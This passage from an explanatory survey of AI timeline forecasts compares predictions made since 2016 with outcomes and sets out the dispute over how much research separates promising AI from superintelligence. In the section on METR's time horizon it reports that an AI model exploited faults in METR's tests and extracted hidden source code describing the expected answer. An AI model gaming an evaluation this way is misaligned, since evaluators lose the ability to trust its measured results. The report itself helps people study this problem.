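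Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can answer that their probabilities are conditional, so they have already allowed for correlation. This is correct in principle, but it requires them to picture a world in which researchers have found the algorithms, made them learn faster than people and cut the running costs, and then to judge how hard it would be to raise money for chip factories there. Investors in that world would presumably be very keen, but people whose intuitions come from a world where none of this has happened will find it difficult to adjust their estimates enough.

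Some steps are also avoidable. A system may not have to learn faster than a person if a company can train it once and copy it. Algorithms that cut running costs far enough would reduce the number of new chips needed. Someone interested only in intellectual work can leave out the robots, and that change alone raises the estimate from 0.4% to about 0.7%.

The product can also be too high if the list leaves out a necessary step. Success at one step can also make later steps harder, for instance if rapid progress leads governments to impose strict regulation or fight over chip supplies. So the objection shows only that multiplying many guesses gives no particular protection against overconfidence, not that 0.4% is too low.

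Davidson also tried a model in which AGI requires several parts. He held the chance of AGI in the first hundred years fixed at about 25%, and his estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Requiring many parts makes early success very unlikely, so more of the 25% falls in later decades. He made no assumption about how many parts researchers had finished by 2020, and he treated the parts as independent, which he calls "fairly unrealistic".

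The same issue affects the whole brain emulation model in Epoch AI's review, which uses dates instead of probabilities. The model separately forecasts when computers, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience will be sufficient to simulate a human brain, and takes the latest of the four dates. Epoch AI points out that better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience. If the dates tend to be early or late together, the last of them will on average come sooner than the model predicts.

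One advantage of a list of steps over a bare date is that people can check some of the steps long before the deadline. In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list, the step with the lowest probability, at 16%, is getting the running cost low enough. If AI that met their other technical requirements became cheap enough to run, changing that 16% to 100% would alone raise their overall estimate from 0.4% to 2.5%.

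## How forecasts made since 2016 compare with what happened

Most dates forecast for human-level AI are still in the future, so nobody can check them yet. But forecasters have also predicted nearer events, such as test scores, product launches and company revenue. Enough of these forecasts have reached their target dates since 2016 to show large errors in both directions.

### Milestones from the 2016 survey

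The respondents in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* also estimated, in May and June 2016, when AI could reach 32 narrower milestones. Here are the dates by which they gave six of these a 50% chance:

| Milestone | Even-odds date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Outscore professional testers on all Atari games | Early 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 did so on the standard set of 57 games in March 2020 |
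| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About January 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019, outside the tournament |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | About January 2026 | Language models could do this by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | In November 2025 DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on a past contest, where the best human had 90 |
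| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | About January 2022 | No robot could |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | Late 2024 | No robot could |

Each date marks even odds, so even well-calibrated forecasts would be too late for about half the milestones and too early for the rest. The size and pattern of the errors are more informative. The Putnam forecast was about 24 years too late. The respondents underestimated programs that work with text and symbols and overestimated how well robots would use their hands. The robot forecasts are harder to refute, though, because the question was when a well-funded lab *could* build such a machine within a year, and perhaps no lab tried hard enough.

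The survey's forecast about Go isn't due yet, since the median answer was around 2034. Respondents had to say when a program could beat the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, two months before the survey began, but it didn't meet that condition. Lee had probably played about 50,000 games in his life, and AlphaGo about a hundred million against itself.

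### Benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad

Forecasts for benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, are easier to score. In August 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. The forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva reached 50.3%. They also expected too little progress on a test of general knowledge and too much on recognising images altered to fool the classifier.

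A larger group made the same kind of error in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a tournament of 169 domain experts and superforecasters. These are the probabilities they gave to what then happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
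| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities would fit them about 65 times as well as the superforecasters'. But better language models caused all four, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

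Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did, and the median expert expected 60 times as much. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

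People's accuracy on these questions also had no clear correlation with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-term results are so far little help in deciding whose long-term estimates to believe. The same may well be true for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

The institute's later panel again underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's forecasts from late 2025 for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the institute published these forecasts.

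This apparent five years of progress in a few weeks was measured on only 15 hard problems, each worth almost seven percentage points. The experts had in effect predicted two correct answers for 2026, and GPT-5.2 gave five. According to a reader's comment below the article, earlier models had already solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 raised the total by only two. The problems also change over time, and models may score lower on a later set. The forecast for 2026 was still too low, because the institute will count the result as at least 33%.

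People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 forecasters, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 compare with the results as follows:

| Measure | Starting point | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
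| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, tasks from hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts were almost exactly right for two benchmarks, too low for two and too high for one. Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on these benchmarks as those who expected it later. Someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect HLMI to take decades if they think benchmarks have little to do with HLMI.

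The revenue forecast was the worst of the six. Part of the error came from starting with an old figure for OpenAI. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19 billion.

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, came third in this contest. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, she concluded that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

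### METR's time horizon

Many recent forecasts use the time horizon measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR also publishes a 50% horizon, which is always longer.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists predicted the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

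The forecasts for December were therefore nearly reached in May. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling about every seven months, but the recent pace is closer to every four. At that pace, 3.1 hours in early May becomes about 12 hours by the end of the year. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, gives figures that imply about nine hours for the newest models, based on their scores on a broader index of capabilities. Neither number is a direct measurement, but both are far above 3.5 hours and also above the eight hours that the median expert expected by 2030.

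Cotra, who now works at METR, had a similar experience. When she made her forecasts for 2026, the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software already seemed much too conservative.

The measurements are very uncertain, though. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could hardly tell how much harder tasks would have to be for the model to fail.

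Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

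### Radiologists, driverless cars and other missed dates

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Software can match radiologists at reading some kinds of scan, but in 2025 American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

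Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about image analysis was much better than his advice to stop training radiologists. If medical schools had followed that advice, hospitals would now be badly short of radiologists.

Car companies also missed the dates they set for self-driving services. In August 2016 Ford promised a ride service by 2021 using cars without steering wheels or pedals. In 2022 it closed Argo AI, the company developing its self-driving system. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat of each car.

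Driverless taxis arrived at about the predicted time, but in very small numbers. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By spring 2025 it was giving about 250,000 paid rides a week, still a tiny share of American car journeys. The optimists were most wrong about how quickly a service that worked in one city would spread to others.

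Heads of AI companies have missed dates for general ability too. In 2024 Musk, who also founded xAI, said AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of such claims, rates this mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Victor Taelin, who runs a small software company, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. By AGI he meant only an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could, but the company did not build one in time.

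In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In September, AI was still writing less than 90% of the software industry's code. Google had said in the spring that AI was writing somewhat more than 30% of its code.

In these examples, company heads made large errors about the following year even though they had access to unreleased models. The examples can't be used to estimate how often company heads are wrong, because people collect their boldest statements.

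### Grading AI 2027

Forecasters rarely publish a detailed scenario and then grade it. In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, in which AI systems automate coding early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo got nearly everything right in "What 2026 Looks Like", his 2021 post about the next five years. He was wrong about some dates. For example, he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in late 2022. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he predicted did not happen. This is a friendly verdict, since the blog's author, Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027*.

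AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with events up to early 2026. Overall, the quantitative measures moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The project raised this figure to about 75% in July 2026.

The predictions varied widely in accuracy. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted increase. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company's valuation did in the scenario.

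Some grades depend on choices the graders made. The 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of one trajectory from the project's original model, but at 66% of the pace of the trajectory on its published graph, which contained an error. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75% even in the first grading, but the graders preferred to average whole categories because seven of the 15 were about computing power.

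The lowest grade, 17%, was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this grade was low mostly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario came out. The grade therefore partly reflects a wrong starting estimate rather than slow progress since then.

Dividing the time the scenario allowed by the measured pace turns the overall grade into a date. The end of 2027 was 32 months after publication, and 32 / 0.65 is about 49 months, so superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. The project's adjusted estimate is mid-2030, because it expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly. The mid-2029 date assumes that the later, much stranger part of the scenario would slow by the same factor as the part that has been checked, and the match between predicted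 and actual revenue in 2025 is only weak evidence about that.

The scenario's figures for the end of 2026 are more demanding, with an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, on its central trajectory. If the true figure is around 12 hours, the scenario was too high by a factor of ten, while the panel's median expert was too low by a factor of about 3.5. But revenue moved further ahead of the scenario during 2026.

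*AI 2027* also predicted an uplift of 1.9 by the end of 2026. Late that year, METR found from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving about twice as fast (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

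That comparison is loose, because uplift compares research with AI to research without it, while METR compared Anthropic's pace with the company's earlier pace, when staff were already using some AI. METR's measure also relies on tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who say faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR says it is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

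### Dates that moved later while scores rose

Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their dates later during 2025, although models were improving all year. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research did the same in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), lowering his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

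Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers publish and update predictions, also moved later, after first moving much closer. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for AGI thresholds such as those on Metaculus went from about fifty years away to about five as of 2025, or around 2030. In July 2026 the site's forecasters gave October 2032 for the first general AI system. The comparison is rough because the five years is a rounded figure for several questions.

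A forecaster can reasonably move a predicted date later even while scores rise. If they expected a score to rise by 13 points in a few months and it rose by 2.5, they have learned that progress is slower than they thought. Someone who expected no rise should move their date earlier after the same result.

The AI Futures Project changed direction again in 2026 and moved its forecasts earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, down from their previous estimate of 5.5. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly earlier dates again. Such frequent changes are a sign of honest updating, but they also show how much a date can depend on the last few models released.

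### Why test scores rose before jobs changed

AI won gold at the Olympiad long before most forecasters expected, but hospitals are still hiring radiologists. One explanation is that benchmarks measure only a narrow part of a job. Radiologists in a study of three hospitals spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as talking to patients and colleagues. A program that read every scan perfectly would still leave most of their work undone.

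METR's choice of tasks supports this explanation. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences between the tasks and real work that METR acknowledges. A computer can mark every task, the tasks don't involve other agents, and few punish a single mistake. AI companies also find it easiest to train models on work that a computer can mark, so the skills that are easiest to test tend to improve fastest. When models had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November update, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

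Tests that imitate a workplace give much lower scores. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, which covers 11 fields and gives AI agents up to eight hours per task. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks, and no model completed any of the legal ones (Tamindir, *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, 2026). But safety filters lowered some scores by blocking work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology.

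Naam makes the strongest case that AI performs worse at real work than on tests. Using company data, he calculates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR-style estimates for comparable models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Much of this gap may come from how people measure a task's length. METR times skilled programmers who don't know the code, and an expert who knows it can be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applies, OpenAI's 16 minutes become 160, and the gap shrinks from 33-fold to 3.3-fold. At one doubling every four months, models would close the remaining gap in about seven months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies, and if that continues, the gap will widen.

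Reliability is another likely reason for the delay. Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart of 50% success doesn't show whether a model can work reliably. For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes.

The two figures differ by a factor of 10.7, or about 3.4 doublings. If both horizons double every four months, 80% success arrives about 14 months after 50% success on the same task. METR fits a logistic curve to success rates, which makes it possible to extend the calculation to 99%:

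3.4 doublings × ln(99) / ln(4) ≈ 11.3 doublings, or about 45 months.

The same curve gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. That estimate is unreliable because METR has too little data so far out on the curve. Still, the calculation suggests that requiring 99% success could delay automation for several years after models first look capable.

This matters more when mistakes have worse consequences. A programmer can run the code, see that it fails and ask the model to try again, but a passenger can't retry a car journey after a crash. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per hundred million miles, so a driverless car has to drive extremely well before anyone can show that it is as safe as they are. This explanation fits the slow spread of driverless taxis better than it fits radiology, where a doctor can check the program's reading.

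Slow adoption is the weakest of the three explanations for AI in general. Revenue in 2025 was almost twice the median forecast, when it should have fallen short if customers were slow to use what models can do. But revenue measures how much people use AI, and a company can spend heavily on AI without replacing any workers.

AI companies offer a better test because their staff know the models well and have strong reasons to use them. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

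Agents still fail at more than half of these tasks, and slow adoption can't explain this, because the company is so eager to use them. But their success rate doubled in about seven months, and the doubling may understate the improvement, because researchers may have given them harder tasks as the models got better.

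## The dispute over how much research separates the first promising systems from superintelligence

Forecasters who expect superintelligence disagree widely about how much work will remain once AI systems start to look promising. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, estimates perhaps 0–30 person-years. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI systems do more than a million person-years of research in a single month. The two figures differ by a factor of over 50,000, though part of the gap comes from different starting points and ways of counting.

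### What Byrnes claims

Byrnes's estimate of 0–30 person-years in *Foom & Doom 1* counts only the research done after a new paradigm first does something clearly impressive, such as helping with AI research or opening up a huge new market. Language models can already do a lot, so the new systems would have to do things that language models can't. Until then, he expects the paradigm to be about as obscure as probabilistic programming is today, with a few good benchmark results, a few niche uses and some enthusiasts.

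This greatly affects the date. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, and Byrnes expects the last stretch to take two years at most. But he guesses that the new paradigm is still 5 to 25 years away.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each, and he believes that it runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random. The cortex evolved for life on the savannah, but people have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets, and they can learn to operate injection-moulding machines without being bred for the task. Byrnes infers that one AI design could also learn every trade by itself, so researchers wouldn't need to do extra work for each field. He adds that the algorithm must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit in the genome.

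Byrnes also compares brain-like AI with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. He says it took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled person, but very little more to get it far beyond. Language models, by contrast, learn mostly by imitating human text. This quickly gives them many abilities, but he thinks it also makes it hard for them to go much beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself from the beginning, so he expects that anything that could stop it short of superintelligence would also have stopped it from becoming impressive.

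Once a system matches people, its developers could run it faster, give it more simulated neurons, or copy it and let the copies share what they learn. Byrnes considers an objection in the style of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that developers could use the same tricks earlier to make up for other weaknesses, making progress through the human range gradual. He replies that gradual progress requires some bottleneck that takes a long time to remove, and he can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, they could search about 100,000 neuroscience papers for the brain's solution.

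He also expects training to be very cheap. He thinks a human-level system would need about a thousandth of the computation that companies used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so this would be about 2 × 10^22. At prices given by a commenter on his post, that much computation cost about $13,000 in 2025. If he is right, a small team could test hundreds of ideas at full scale, which today's AI companies can't afford to do.

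If such a powerful and cheap method exists, someone might be expected to have found it already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that would be very profitable. But he points out that mathematicians haven't proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize, and that a proof could still turn out to be short. This example shows that a simple idea can be hard to find, but not that little work remains once someone has found most of it.

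### The replies to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised several objections in the comments. He argued that an algorithm with a simple core can still take years to develop. The essentials of modern language models would fit in a 30-page guide, he said, but researchers needed many years to learn what to put in it.

Greenblatt also expects weaker versions of the new paradigm to come first. If the final version can run on a gaming computer, an earlier and less efficient version should work on a large cluster. He thinks this earlier version could automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on one gaming chip. In his view, the slow part would be improving the algorithms from perhaps a thousandth of the brain's efficiency to the brain's level. That work could plausibly be the bottleneck that Byrnes couldn't find.

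Greenblatt also reads the AlphaZero example as less favourable to Byrnes. He estimates that going from a skilled Go player to far beyond the best human, a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations of human ability, took 30 to 300 times as much computing power. For AI in general, he expects ten times the computing power to add only about 1.2 standard deviations near the level of the best people. At that rate, the same gain would take about 38,000 times as much computing power.

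These numbers measure computing power, though, and AlphaZero's designers didn't have to invent anything new while it was training. If a human-level system ran on one gaming chip, a large AI company could use the chips it already owns to give the system 38,000 times as much computing power. So this objection depends on Byrnes being wrong about how much hardware such a system needs.

A better reason to doubt the comparison comes from Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, which points out that the systems furthest above human level, such as AlphaGo, learned in environments that contained only their one task. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, with a clear winner each time. An AI that is learning to run a company has no such simulator. People learn to run companies without one, as Byrnes would say, but it takes them decades, and they learn a great deal from one another.

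Another commenter based an objection on evolution, which makes small changes and keeps the useful ones. If the brain's algorithm contains twenty innovations (the commenter made up the number), each was probably useful when it first appeared. Researchers might build something impressive with twelve of them and then need a lot more work to find the other eight. Someone else replied that people who copy a finished machine don't add its parts in the order they evolved. If you copy a steam engine piece by piece, it may not run until you add the last piece.

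Byrnes answers that a system with important pieces missing wouldn't be impressive, so his count wouldn't have started yet. This makes his estimate easier to defend but less informative, because some of the difficult work now comes before the count starts. His claim still implies that no half-finished version will do valuable things that language models can't, whereas Greenblatt expects that one will.

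They also disagree about whether developers could mix the two approaches. Greenblatt thinks that a brain-like system would do better with a lot of imitation added, which would make progress smoother. Byrnes thinks the imitation would get in the way. He argues that Alice would learn less by automatically repeating whatever Bob said in the same situation than by noticing that she didn't understand him and asking. Neither can test this without a brain-like system to train.

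### How much language-model algorithms have improved

The history of language models is one test of whether simple algorithms usually take years of refinement. Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given level halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of about 4,000 in eight years. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that most of this reduction did not come from better learning algorithms. He thinks the core algorithm's efficiency has improved less than tenfold since researchers adopted the transformer around 2018, or about 30% a year.

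He relies mainly on Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, and found that these accounted for a factor of less than ten. From other published work, they attributed less than another factor of ten to innovations they hadn't tested. That leaves a factor of at least 220 to explain.

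Much of the rest seems to come from algorithms that help more as models get larger. Suppose the transformer is 5 times as efficient as the older design in a small model and 50 times as efficient in a large one. A company that adopted it in 2018 and then only bought more chips would appear to have improved its algorithms tenfold, even though it hadn't changed them.

Better training data accounts for some of the progress as well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer for this reason. Byrnes gives the example of nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy. It cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the price fell by a factor of about 600. Byrnes guesses that this breaks down as

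6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (tuning to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600.

Byrnes says he is no expert and has never trained a language model. After a commenter listed about fifteen innovations that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, he raised his own estimate from a factor of 3–5 to a factor of 10. Another commenter objected that he had left out the training methods that taught models to reason, which have probably done more for their abilities than any gain in efficiency. Byrnes agrees that these methods matter but puts them in a separate category.

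Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the computation needed to match an existing level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, depending on how the data are averaged. This measures how quickly others can catch up with the best models, partly by using better data, so it doesn't directly contradict Byrnes. The estimate for the following year has an 80% interval from 2 to 200, which is too wide to justify relying heavily on any of these numbers.

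Byrnes thinks his low figure supports the view that researchers who try something in machine learning soon get close to the best that their data and hardware allow. He quotes a 2018 guess by Christiano, who imagined giving good graduate students from 1990 all the technology of 2017 except its AI. Christiano thought it plausible that twenty of them could nearly catch up with the field in three years, which would be 60 graduate-years of work for almost three decades of progress.

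However, a small gain in efficiency can take a lot of work. If thousands of researchers spent eight years making the core algorithm ten times as efficient, they may have been close to the limit, as Byrnes believes. Or large improvements may exist but be very hard to find, which would suggest that the last stretch to superintelligence could take a long time. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar point about algorithms that improve with scale, which can support an argument for or against rapid software progress, depending on one's other assumptions. Byrnes himself doesn't consider the analogy with language models very strong evidence.

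### A million person-years in a month

In October 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company runs 330,000 copies of an AI researcher that is better than any human and thinks 57 times as fast. Byrnes worked out how much research this would be:

330,000 copies × 57 × 1/12 year ≈ 1.6 million person-years.

A hundred people would need about 16,000 years to put in that much time. Byrnes asked what these researchers were supposed to be doing every day. Nobody who builds language models has worked specifically on their knowledge of injection moulding, for instance, so the researchers can't be spending the time on one industry after another.

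Eli Lifland, the *AI 2027* author who specialised in its forecasts of timelines and of the final stretch to superintelligence, replied that most of the copies would add little because they all work at once. The scenario has 3,300 times as many researchers as a team of a hundred, but he suggested that they might be only about 50 times as productive. The month's work would then be

50 × 57 / 12 ≈ 240 years for a team of a hundred,

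which Lifland rounds to 250. In the formula *N*^λ, this is a parallelisation penalty of λ ≈ 0.48, since 3,300^0.48 is about 50. Here is the same month of research for three different teams:

| Team | Time needed at λ = 0.48 | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 330,000 researchers | About 4.8 years | About 1.6 million |
| 100 researchers | About 240 years | About 24,000 |
| 1 researcher | About 2,200 years | About 2,200 |

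Byrnes's calculation is therefore correct, but most of the difference between his 30 person-years and *AI 2027*'s 1.6 million comes from the size of the workforce. If the comparison is with a team of a hundred, the ratio falls from over 50,000 to about 800.

Lifland also pointed out that the AI researchers would have only a month's worth of computing power for their experiments, however fast they think. They would spend much of the extra time choosing experiments carefully, checking the code and analysing the results, and would also explore many theories that lead nowhere. The scenario's company uses a huge amount of thinking to save computing power, which is much scarcer.

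So the 1.6 million person-years is the labour available in the scenario, not an estimate of how much the task requires. If the company had enough chips to run twice as many copies, the total would double, but superintelligence would be no harder to build. Lifland's account supports this reading. In an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), he says that the team did most of the computing forecast early and carried it over into the story, while the forecast for the final stretch mainly explained their reasoning.

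Lifland estimates that the work would take at least thousands of person-years and probably many more. He reasons that the leading companies put in between hundreds and the low thousands of person-years of relevant research each year, and that superintelligence is probably more than a year of current progress beyond the first importantly useful AI. Diminishing returns and the parallelisation penalty push the figure up. He gives something as fast as Byrnes's scenario only about a 5% chance.

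The two men also start their estimates from different kinds of AI, Lifland from systems that grow out of today's methods and Byrnes from a paradigm that nobody has got to work yet. Byrnes could accept that language models would need a million person-years of research to reach superintelligence, but he would take this as a sign that they are the wrong approach.

### How long people would need without AI

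The *AI 2027* team also estimated how long each stage would take if people had to do all the research themselves. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, imagined a fixed number of researchers with a fixed supply of chips. They started from a superhuman coder, an AI that does the programming in AI research as well as the best human programmer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies:

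| Next stage | People alone (median) | 80% range | With AI doing research (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher but is faster | 4 years | 1.5 to 10 years | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than any human researcher | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | About 4 months |
| Superintelligence | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | About 2 months |

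(Kokotajlo and Lifland also allowed a 15% chance that the superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, which would make the first stage take no time at all.)

The medians for people alone add up to 118 years, or 59,000 person-years with 500 researchers. This figure is only rough, because adding the medians of such lopsided ranges doesn't generally give the median of the total, and because the range for the last stage runs from less than four years to several times the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed.

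The 19 years come from a simple calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that it takes ten years of research at the 2025 pace to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to match the best. Total research therefore grows from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. They defined the superintelligent researcher as twice as large a jump on a logarithmic scale, so the total has to grow by 1.5 twice more:

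15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years.

If the step from the median researcher to the best took ten years instead of five, the same formula would give 60 years. If it took one year, the formula would give about 2.3 years. Their range for that step, 1 to 25 years, produces almost the whole range in the table. So the estimate depends mostly on how hard it is to turn an average AI researcher into an outstanding one, which nobody has done yet.

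The speed-up from AI is just as uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland put it at 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for the superhuman researcher, 250 for the superintelligent researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence. To get the 25, they first asked what would happen if every researcher worked thirty times as fast with no extra computing power. Six AI safety researchers had said that with a tenth of their computing power they would work at about 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at the leading companies needs more computation, and extended it to 22% for a thirtieth of the power. That gives

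30 × 22% ≈ 7.

They multiplied this by 3 for having thirty times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best. They then lowered the result because copies of one AI share the same blind spots, and got 26. A second survey gave 24. A third method, which multiplied separate guesses about each kind of improvement, gave 417, and they set it aside because it felt too high. They may have been right, but the decision shows how much of the forecast is judgement, as they say themselves.

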